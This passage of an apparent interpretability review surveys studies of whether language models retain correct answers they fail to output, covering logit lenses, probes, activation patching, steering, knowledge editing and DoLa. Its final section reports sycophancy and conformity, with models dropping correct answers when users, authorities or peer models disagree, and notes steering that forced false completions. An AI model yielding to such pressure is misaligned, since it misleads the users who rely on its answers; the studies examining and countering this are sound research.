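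Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the true answer in the subject's name. In a name such as "Honda Aviator", GPT-2 could have copied "Honda" without knowing anything about the product. They multiplied the two heads' attention to the false token by ten and compared both kinds of prompt. The true answer beat the false one in 71% of the prompts that contained it and in 23% of the others. The 23% better indicates how often GPT-2 had stored the fact and would output it if the false answer were weaker.

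The researchers also replaced the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt named Apple as the developer before asking. The share of correct completions then fell below 90% when they multiplied the two heads' attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads therefore seem to reduce copying in general, not just the copying of falsehoods, and they make a correct answer more likely only when the word to be copied is false.

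GPT-2's tendency to copy depends heavily on how closely the second sentence repeats the first. With the original wording, the true answer won in 412 of 10,000 prompts. Changing the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" raised this to 2,186. When both sentences began with "Many people know", it fell to 10. Dotsinski and colleagues used a somewhat different set of prompts and turned the second sentence into a question, and the true answer won in 49.8% of cases.

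How often the true answer wins also depends partly on the false answer it competes with. Ortu and colleagues found that the true answer won more often when the two words had similar meanings. In Pythia-6.9B, it won almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs, compared with 30% overall.

It is also debatable whether "Google" is a mistake. "Redefine" at the start of a prompt is arguably an instruction to accept the new claim, just as Rana's prompts included an instruction not to say "Paris". GPT-2 probably wasn't following the instruction, because it copied the false answer at least as often when the prompt began with "Fact Check" or "Review". A model trained to follow instructions might well follow it, and "Google" would then be the right response. Researchers studying errors in such a model should use prompts that make clear that the user wants the true answer.

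The pattern was harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Neither answer's logit moved much in the first 15 of its 32 layers, and the last layer alone supplied about half of the final logits. Dotsinski and colleagues adjusted the heads that contributed most, but this raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The computation may be spread over more heads, or the logit lens may work poorly on the model's earlier layers.

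Averages can also hide important heads. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search over the whole dataset would have missed it.

### When neither answer wins

A margin compares only two tokens. If the final logits were 6 for Canberra, 5 for Sydney and 8 for "the", Canberra would have a margin of +1 over Sydney even though the model would output "the".

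The model often gave neither answer when researchers changed the heads' attention. In the question format, Dotsinski and colleagues report that the true answer's share rose from 49.8% to 94% after the change, but that share excludes prompts on which the model gave neither answer. Of all 4,329 prompts, the model gave the true answer on 2,751 (64%), the false one on 175 and something else on 1,403. In the tenfold test of Campregher and colleagues, GPT-2 gave neither answer on 45% of the prompts that did not contain the true answer. Recording the highest logit among all other tokens would reveal such cases without running the model again.

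### Facts that survive an edit

Knowledge editing creates a similar pair of answers. It changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer, such as the name of a new president. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether edited models retained the old answer. They edited models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and put text about the old answer before the question, such as a question about whether Joe Biden is the president.

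With one editing method, AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to every plain question, but it returned to the old answer in 73% of cases when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first. The researchers had built the test set from facts on which at least one of three editing methods had already failed in this way, so 73% is not the failure rate for edits in general.

They then applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP module at the last position. The old answer had a much higher decoded probability in the output of some late attention modules than in their input, while the MLPs tended to lower it. At the subject's position, the old answer ranked below the new one in the early layers. Attention therefore seems to bring the old fact back in the late layers.

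Some individual heads gave the old answer a decoded probability above 0.1. Removing them changed the model's output probabilities, shown here for one editing method, ROME:

| | Old answer | Old answer, heads removed | New answer | New answer, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 36% | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 37% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 40% | 14% | 21% |

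The heads clearly contribute to the old answer's return, but it stayed ahead on average in all three models without them.

Every prefix names the old answer, so it is unclear how much of this probability comes from the old fact. The heads could be copying "Biden" from the prompt, just as GPT-2's heads copied "Google". A prefix about a politician who was never president would show how much probability copying alone can produce. For further evidence, Xie and colleagues split each head's output matrix into separate directions and kept those that contributed most to the old answer. In one head, the top five tokens decoded from these directions included the old answer in 73% of cases and the new answer in under 2%. But they had selected the directions for supporting the old answer, so a large difference was to be expected.

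### Errors without a false statement

Most errors occur without a false statement in the prompt, so the researcher has to choose the rival. One option is to take it from a dataset. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) measures the margin of "Virginia" over "Milan" after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". Milan does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it from there. But the model may never have favoured Milan, and a margin over an implausible rival helps little in explaining why a model makes a mistake.

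*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses rivals that models do often rank above the right answer. Given "An animal that cannot fly is a", for example, models often rank "bird" higher. The researchers tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, each with a negated and an ordinary version. The models ranked the right answer above the rival in 92 to 97% of ordinary prompts but only 45 to 58% of negated ones. Yet in 95 to 98% of pairs, adding the negation moved the margin between the two answers towards the right one.

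Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models process the negation correctly, but that attention in later layers promotes words associated with the negated term. The shift in the margin supports only part of this, because it can occur while the right answer is still far behind. Their intervention on attention is stronger evidence. Restricting the later layers' attention to the first and current tokens raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points. Reading the answer from an earlier layer with the logit lens raised it by 2 to 16 points. Both ranges use the best layer in each model, chosen on the same prompts, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Even with restricted attention, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

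On real benchmarks, finding a suitable rival takes much of the work. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected failures from small Qwen3 models and looked for the first wrong token in each response. Four language models proposed the token, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then searched for an alternative that would have put the response back on a correct path, starting with the model's ten most probable tokens. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than one.

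| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | No suitable alternative found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

For each usable pair, they divided the margin among the tokens of the prompt instead of among the model's components. The method works backwards from the output to the input, assigning each hidden state a share of the margin. In one case, a user had forbidden commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against the comma in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

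The method explained most of the usable failures on every benchmark except MATH. In a closer analysis of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the prompt tokens explained 34. Only about a fifth of all failures had a usable pair, so these results suggest the method explains roughly one in eight benchmark failures. Whether a failure counts as explained is also a matter of judgement. Two people looked at the highlighted prompts and agreed on only 47 to 71% of cases before they discussed their criteria.

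Following the contributions through the layers clarified some of the remaining failures. For example, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request and then give names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The contribution from the brackets in the prompt overtook that from "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in later layers and finished 5.25 logits ahead. Errors in arithmetic mostly stayed unexplained. In one, the model chose the wrong digit while computing a power, and no word in the prompt was responsible.

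Tan and colleagues tested the attributions by masking the highest-ranked prompt tokens. This displaced the wrong token in all 60 cases, with fewer than two tokens masked on average. Any replacement token counted as a success, so the test does not show how often the better alternative took the wrong token's place.

Requiring a one-logit lead is sensible for attribution, since small differences can come from numerical error. It is a drawback for measuring retained answers, because it excludes the failures in which the better token was closest in probability to the wrong one. At a lead of one logit, the wrong token is about 2.7 times as probable as the better one. If the wrong token had a probability of 0.5, the requirement would exclude failures in which the better token had at least 0.18.

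## Interventions that test whether a retained answer affects the output

A correct answer that researchers can read from a hidden state may have no influence on what the model writes. Each attention head and MLP neuron responds only to certain directions in the residual stream, but a probe can use any direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a head receives the state through a matrix $W$, adding a vector $d$ with $Wd = 0$ changes nothing in that head, even if a probe can easily detect $d$. The answer may also be stored at a token position that later layers don't use. In other cases, the answer may affect the output, but a competing answer still receives more probability.

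*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined how much of a probe's signal a model uses. It split hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It then ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the output was to them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped the output substantially more often than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe, or an equal number chosen at random.

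Testing whether a retained answer affects the output requires changing the model's computation. Researchers can copy an activation from another run (activation patching), switch off a component (ablation) or add a vector to the hidden state (steering).

### Copying, removing and adding

Patching usually copies a saved activation from a run with the correct answer into a run with a wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measures the effect by normalised recovery, the fraction of the gap between the two runs' margins that the copied activation closes. If Canberra's margin over Sydney is +3 in the correct run, −2 in the wrong run and +0.5 after patching, recovery is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

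This recovery is weaker evidence than it appears, because a patch that only damaged the computation might leave the two cities with equal logits, which gives a margin of 0 and a recovery of 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the wrong run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so general damage lowers that probability and improves the margin. They advise checking the logits individually. If Canberra's logit rose from 6 to 8.5, the patch brought in support for Canberra. If Sydney's instead fell from 8 to 5.5, the margin is the same +0.5, but the patch may only have damaged support for Sydney.

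A more basic difficulty for retained answers is that the copied activation comes from a run that answered correctly, so it may bring the answer with it. High recovery shows that an answer at that site can reach the output, but the failing run may have had no answer there. Removing the suspected trace from the failing run is a more direct test. If taking it out of layer 20 lowered Canberra's margin from −2 to −5, level with Melbourne's, the trace had been adding 3 points, too few to make Canberra the output.

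Ablation can remove whatever supports the retained answer or whatever supports its rival. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital. If switching off an attention head that promotes Sydney makes the model write "Canberra", the rest of the model's computation in the original run must have favoured Canberra over the other remaining cities.

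Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction during the run:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, or dose, of the intervention. If the intervention makes the model write "Canberra", the answer could have come from $d$ or from the model. A direction that points towards the token "Canberra" supplies the answer. A direction computed from other questions, such as the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, contains nothing specific to Australia, so the answer came from the model.

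### Editing a count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) applied several of these tests to one piece of information. They gave six open models (20 to 120 billion parameters) strings of identical items and asked how many items each string contained. Each model counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly.

A linear readout could recover the count from the last prompt token at every depth tested. For lengths the models could handle, the readout's rounded value at the best layer, usually an early one, was exactly right 69 to 96% of the time. In three models, it was right 19 to 38 percentage points more often than the model's own answer, scored by its first token.

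Dai and Fan then moved the last token's state along the readout's direction so that the readout gave a different count. The model's answer stayed the same at essentially every layer of every model, although some edits were large. In one model, changing the readout's count by twenty items moved the state by 57% of the distance between two genuine count states.

Copying the whole last-layer state from a run with a different count made each of the six models produce the first token of the other run's answer in 20 out of 20 trials. This result is close to guaranteed, because the model computes its output from that state. Copying only the readable coordinate never transferred the answer, while copying everything except that coordinate did. This comparison is more informative because it rules out the coordinate as what transfers the answer. It does little to identify what does, however, since the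 coordinate made up only 3 to 9% of the squared difference between two count states.

Dai and Fan also edited the states at the items themselves, using several directions along which those states vary with the count. From the middle layers on, shifting the count by one item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 items in three of the six models. The other three hardly responded. So at least three models use the count they have accumulated, but they read it from the item positions before forming an answer at the last token. An experiment confined to the last token would not have detected this.

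Almost all of this evidence comes from lengths at which the models usually count correctly. At longer lengths, where they no longer do, shifting the count at the items moved the answer by at most 0.1 per item. The readout was exactly right in at most 11% of these cases, less often than the models' own answers, so there was little of the correct count left to recover. The early layers retained only a rough sense of magnitude.

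### Flipping a wrong sign

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied ordinary errors made by five open models as they calculated 4×4 determinants and solved integrals by parts. In both tasks, a single wrong sign can ruin an otherwise correct solution. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B got every product and sum right but wrote one minus where a plus belonged, and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and intervened only there.

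Under the logit lens, the written sign's lead over the other sign peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. In most models, direct logit attribution traced this lead to a few late MLP layers. Some of these layers pushed towards minus even when the model correctly wrote plus. Others reinforced whichever sign was already ahead.

Switching off any one of these layers had almost no effect, except in Llama-3.3-70B. Switching off five together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 4.3 logits in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen on determinants, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Phi-4, where the median lead was 17.8 logits, replacing the outputs of fifteen layers with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.3.

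The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers they had identified. This table gives the share of signs that flipped at the highest dose:

| | Minus in wrong solutions, determinants | Minus in wrong solutions, integrals | Correct minus, determinants | Correct plus, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 79% |
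| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

The effect is specific to the direction, since a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs. The location of the errors didn't predict the effect. Phi's errors were among the most sharply located, with 97 to 100% peaking late, but its signs rarely flipped. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this failure before scoring the held-out cases. They suggest that layers with a fixed push are easier to overcome than layers that reinforce the current sign. That doesn't fit their results for Llama, the clearest case of reinforcement, because its signs flipped more often than those of Qwen, the clearest case of a fixed push. Phi's very large leads, spread over about fifteen layers, better explain its resistance.

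None of these flips is good evidence that the model had retained the correct sign, because there are only two signs, and weakening minus produces plus whether or not anything in the network supported plus. The same intervention also made 95% of Llama's correct minus signs on determinants incorrect, and 9 of the 42 flips in its wrong solutions reversed a sign that was already correct. The direction represents minus but does not distinguish incorrect minus signs from correct ones.

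Patching didn't uncover a retained sign either. The researchers replaced one layer's activation at the token before the sign with an average from correct solutions, and this corrected almost no wrong answers. Using an average from wrong solutions did break correct answers, 79 of 107 in Mistral at the highest dose. But an average over other problems may not contain the sign that a given problem needs, so the failed repair is only weak evidence that the model hadn't computed it.

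### Recovering answers by contrasting layers

Another approach leaves the hidden states alone and changes how the model picks its next token. Chuang and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, DoLa, in 2023. They reasoned that late layers add factual knowledge, so the correct answer's probability should rise towards the end of the network even when it doesn't rise enough to win. DoLa therefore scores each token by how much it gained:

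$$\text{score}(y) = \log \frac{q_L(y)}{q_\ell(y)}$$

Here $q_L$ is the final distribution and $q_\ell$ is the logit lens's distribution at an earlier layer. From a set of candidate layers, DoLa picks the one whose distribution differs most from the final distribution. It excludes tokens with a low final probability, because otherwise a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million could get the highest score.

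Suppose the earlier layer gives Canberra 0.01 and Sydney 0.40, and the final layer gives them 0.12 and 0.87. Canberra's probability has grown twelvefold and Sydney's only about twofold, so DoLa answers "Canberra". If the earlier layer instead gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.26, as layer 20 did in the earlier example, Canberra's probability shrinks to about a sixth while Sydney's more than triples, and DoLa increases Sydney's lead over Canberra. The method can help when a correct answer emerges late and ranks just below a wrong one, but it makes late suppression worse.

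Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, re-tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. The original results covered only the first Llama family. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, which asks for the true continuation of a news text:

| | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
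|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

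Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests, with each model using the best settings the researchers found for it. Part of Llama 1's published gain came from how answers were scored. The original work added up DoLa's scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. Correcting this lowered DoLa's result from 0.64 to 0.52 on a second TruthfulQA measure, the total probability of the true answers. The unmodified model scored 0.41.

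To explain the failures, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tracked correct and incorrect answers with the logit lens. Both had low probabilities through most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. If each answer's later probability is divided by its early one, both divisors are therefore tiny, and the lens's biases could easily determine which is smaller. This pattern undermines DoLa's assumption about how answers develop, though other methods might still recover a correct answer from the same models.

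They found similar unreliability in function vectors, which sum the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. Adding the vector while the model processes a prompt without examples should make it perform the task. Across 36 models and 11 tasks, the default settings achieved at least 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best settings raised that share to 52%.

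### Predicting where steering will work

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) asked whether the logit lens can identify steerable concepts and layers in advance. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token first at a given layer. For each concept, Billa took the average hidden state of prompts with a chosen answer, subtracted the average for other prompts, added the difference to the hidden states of those other prompts, and measured how much the chosen answer's probability rose.

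Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in five models. Part of this correlation is a floor effect, because concepts that the lens can't decode at all also can't be steered. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 or more in the other three. When Billa compared concepts whose prompts and numbers of possible answers differed, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

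A trained probe classified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect, so a probe's accuracy at a layer does not show that steering there will work. Using the lens to choose a layer gave a near-optimal one for four of five kinds of task. For geography it gave layer 25, where steering was 0.1% as effective as at layer 22. The tuned lens gave the right layer for geography but did much worse on three of the other tasks. Its worse results make sense because a late steering vector passes through the model's own unembedding, with no learned correction. For the same reason, the close link between the lens and steering partly follows from how the two methods work.

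Among the prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, the lens at its best layer ranked the correct answer first for 17% in arithmetic, 10% in word transformation, 3% in analogies, 1% in geography and none in sequences. A method that works best where the answer is already readable with the lens therefore suits few of these errors.

Billa's experiments also steer the model towards a chosen answer whether or not it is correct. In one demonstration, steering made Gemma complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". High lens accuracy at a layer predicts that researchers can change the output by steering there, but not that steering recovers an answer the model already had.

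### When an intervention changes nothing

An intervention may fail because it targets the wrong place, as the counting experiment shows, or because it targets too few places. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an output that requires two components at once. Copying only one of them from the correct run restores nothing, because the other is still wrong. This could be why copying one layer at a time recovered almost nothing in the study of right and wrong answers about finance and medicine.

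The form of the intervention also matters. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studied a tiny model of 25.7 million parameters that had learned to infer causes from data. In some cases the model followed a misleading correlation, although a probe could read the causal structure from its hidden states. Copying whole states at the evidence tokens from a counterpart run without the problem reproduced 89% of the behaviour change caused by erasing the evidence. Adding a single direction at the same site reduced the pull towards the misleading answer from 0.38 to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, still well above the target of 0.08. Xun concludes that no such direction is sufficient at that site, but only two strengths were tested, and a higher one might have reduced the pull further.

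An intervention can have an effect that the measurement is too coarse to detect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout identified the truth perfectly in models that gave false answers to a rival. Small pushes along the readout's direction produced no true answers in 1,000 trials with one model, which rules out an increase of more than about 0.3 percentage points in the rate of true answers. But the model never told the rival the truth without the pushes either, so a push that closed half the margin between the false and true answers would have gone unnoticed unless the margin itself was recorded.

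Other components can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described how switching off one attention layer led another to contribute more. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that work was about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation across model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. A head that strongly promotes Sydney could therefore look unimportant when a researcher removes it.

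Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that also affects how to interpret late suppression. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the verdict's margin. They then set these neurons to several values between those they take for a true statement and for its false counterpart. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal they received. Of these, 52 worked against the verdict and 16 reinforced it.

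On this account, some components always oppose the leading answer, and an ablation that weakens that answer also weakens their opposition, without switching anything on. The 52 to 16 split may not be typical, because the researchers chose directions connected to words for truth and falsity. But they used only statements that the models judged correctly, so a late neuron that lowers the correct answer's logit in a failed run may do the same in successful runs.

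### When an intervention changes too much

Patching can put a model in a state it would never produce on its own. Suppose natural states are vectors of length at most 1, and two of them are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first entry of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), whose length is about 1.27. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting of this kind, enough patches of single entries will always produce such states, and reports that they are common in practice. The model may then respond in ways that reveal little about its normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes one such case, where patching a few directions changed the answer through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

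The choice of comparison run also changes the measured effect. Zhang and Nanda made GPT-2 XL fail on facts either by adding random noise to the subject's tokens or by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak effect of restoring the MLPs' original activations was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend replacement.

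Strong enough steering can make a model output almost any answer. If we ignore normalisation, adding $\alpha(w_{\text{Melbourne}} - w_{\text{Sydney}})$ to the final state, where $w$ is a token's row in the unembedding, raises Melbourne's margin over Sydney in proportion to $\alpha$, without limit. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, steering towards the correct first token usually produced that token, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

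Three controls help separate an answer the model retained from one the intervention forced. The first is a shift of the same size in a random direction, applied at the same place. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, shifting Dai and Fan's count moved the answer by 0.34 per item, but a random shift moved it by 0.20, so more than half of the apparent effect may have come from disturbing the model in general.

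The second check is to steer equally hard towards unrelated answers of the same type. If steering at layer 20 produces "Canberra" but equally strong steering towards "Melbourne" or "Perth" fails, the run that gave the wrong answer probably already contained something that favoured "Canberra". If all three attempts succeed, the experiment shows only that the layer is easy to steer.

The third is to check for damage to other behaviour, including answers that were already right. Agarwal and colleagues' results on correct signs show why this matters. Billa measured how much steering changed the output on 50 unrelated prompts. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) made limiting side effects part of the training. They used prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:" and trained interventions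 to flip the answer between Berlin and Paris, leave the probabilities of other tokens alone, and change as few activations as possible.

Multiplying existing activations by learned numbers worked about as well as adding learned vectors, but used 912 parameters instead of about 1.46 million for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Adding vectors flipped more answers on the training prompts, but much of that advantage disappeared on new ones. Interventions that were very effective in training also tended to disturb unrelated tokens more on new prompts.

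## Correct answers that models drop when users or peers disagree

A model that answers a question correctly often changes its answer when someone disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model goes along with a user, and conformity when it goes along with a group. These errors are useful for studying retained answers because the same model answers the same question correctly when nobody objects. Researchers have studied them with lenses, probes, patching and ablation, and have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the model still retains the correct answer.

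In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's opinion favouring a wrong option to exam questions. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 64% of the time on average, though this includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8. When three other models all argued for the same wrong option, Llama switched to it on 76% of these questions. For comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites about 32% for the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, who heard a whole group give a wrong answer before answering themselves.

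### Reading the answer letter

Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions and read the option letters at the position where the model answers. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct letter and the user's letter through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither stood out in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct letter became the stronger of the two if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's letter did if the prompt contained one. The researchers describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But they also note that the model never formed a strong preference for the correct letter once a user had given an opinion, so the late layers had no decoded answer to override.

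Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, go further and conclude that the model erases the correct answer. They added wrong hints to medical exam questions and attributed them to people ranging from first-year students to licensed physicians. For Gemma-2-9B, they trained a probe to identify the correct letter in runs without a hint, then applied it to runs in which a physician's hint had changed the answer. In the late layers, the probe's accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern in Llama. Their probe's accuracy fell to 19% under the peers' arguments, and to 1.5% when the prompt presented those arguments as the model's own earlier messages.

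Accuracy below chance means that the probe consistently picks a different letter, presumably the hinted one. Like Dingeto's probe, it may have learned to detect the answer that the model was about to give, which could happen whether or not the correct answer survives. One example in Joswin and colleagues also fits poorly with erasure. Asked to reason about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly worked out that the urine would have a low pH and low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high. The model still had the relevant facts but matched them to the wrong letter.

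Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to weaken the peer pressure inside the model by subtracting the average difference between runs with and without peers from the hidden state at layer 25. This lowered the wrong option's probability by 32.5 percentage points, but the correct option gained only 10.5. The other two wrong options gained the remaining 22 points, or about 11 each. If the correct answer had been a strong second choice, it should have gained most of the freed probability. The intervention may have disturbed the hidden state in other ways, but the result gives no evidence that the model retained a strong preference for the correct answer at that layer.

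*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports a more favourable result for open questions. When a question assumed a falsehood and asked about something else, Minerva-7B went along with the falsehood on 18 of 25 facts. The researchers then took 25 cases in which the J-lens still ranked the true answer highly, and removed the false answer's J-lens direction while the model wrote its reply. The model gave the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction or an unrelated word's direction restored the correct answer in none. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so 11 correct ones are unlikely to be luck.

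In the same paper, removing a probe's truth direction restored no correct answers. This result can't support the paper's conclusion that the direction has no influence on the output, because removing a direction that carried the truth should make a false answer more likely.

### Where the user's opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the effect of a user's opinion from how the model ordinarily chooses an answer. They ran each question in three versions. Suppose the correct option is (D), helium. The plain version has only the question and its options. The deceptive version adds a user who believes the answer is (B), hydrogen. The label-swapped version has no opinion but exchanges the two letters, so helium becomes (B). The model answers "B" in both altered versions, but that answer is wrong only in the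 deceptive one.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens gave all four letters about the same probability up to layer 16, after which one letter's probability rose sharply. Copying the last token's hidden state from the plain run into the label-swapped run had no effect before layer 17, but copying it into the deceptive run began to restore the correct letter at around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

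Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups:

| | Opinion heads | Answer retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in Llama | 0–16 | 17–31 |
| Copying their plain-run output restores the original letter in | the deceptive run | both altered runs |
| A probe on their output in the plain run finds | neither answer clearly | the correct answer |
| A probe on their output in the deceptive run finds | the user's answer | the user's answer |

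Switching off one opinion head raised Llama's accuracy in deceptive runs by up to 44 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential heads with their values from plain runs cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was spread across more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where 19% and 23% of answers, respectively, were still sycophantic after the outputs of ten heads were replaced.

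Switching off a head adds no information about helium, so the failing run still contained what the model needed to answer correctly. But the correct letter wasn't readable at the answer position, because the retrieval heads had fetched the user's letter instead.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes the retrieval step in more detail. Sun, Kong and colleagues placed persuasive passages before factual questions and found that a few middle-layer attention heads had most of the effect on the answer, chiefly one in layer 17 of Llama 3. This head copies whichever option it attends to. When persuasion succeeds, it attends to a wrong option instead, and its output switches from the correct answer to that option with no uncertain stage in between. A readout at the answer position could then give the correct letter almost no probability, even though redirecting that one head would restore the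 correct answer. This may also be why Dingeto's probe, which reads the hidden states at the options, could find answers that models were hiding on instruction.

Eight of the ten most influential opinion heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, so these heads do more than copy a letter. Seven of the top ten also appeared in the base version of Llama, before instruction tuning, although the tuned model's strongest heads had more than twice the effect. Stronger opinion heads need not make a model give in more often overall. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models gave in to peers at least as often as their tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families.

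A user can also object without suggesting another answer, such as by asking "Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the top ten heads were the same in this case as when the user suggested an answer. Several of the other six strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the objection, and replacing their output with its value from before the objection helped to restore that answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer. This is the clearest sign of active suppression in these experiments, but the heads may encode the answer only because it is still in the conversation.

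*Gotta Catch them all* also separates the stages of sycophancy by depth. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had Gemma 2 respond to 948 social situations as a persona that was warm, flattering or afraid of conflict. The three kinds of agreement passed through three stages:

| Stage | Where it peaked |
|---|---|
| The hidden states of the three personas are easiest to tell apart | layer 18 |
| Removing the directions specific to a persona affects the output most | layers 22 to 26 |
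| The logit lens shows the personas committing to different words | layers 32 to 33 |

Removing those directions had about 80 times as much effect at the second stage as at layer 18, but even then the effect was less than 7% of that of deleting the whole state. The study didn't measure whether the model retained a correct answer, but it shows that the best layer for a probe can be four to eight layers before the one where an intervention works, and about fourteen layers before the one where the lens shows the difference most clearly.

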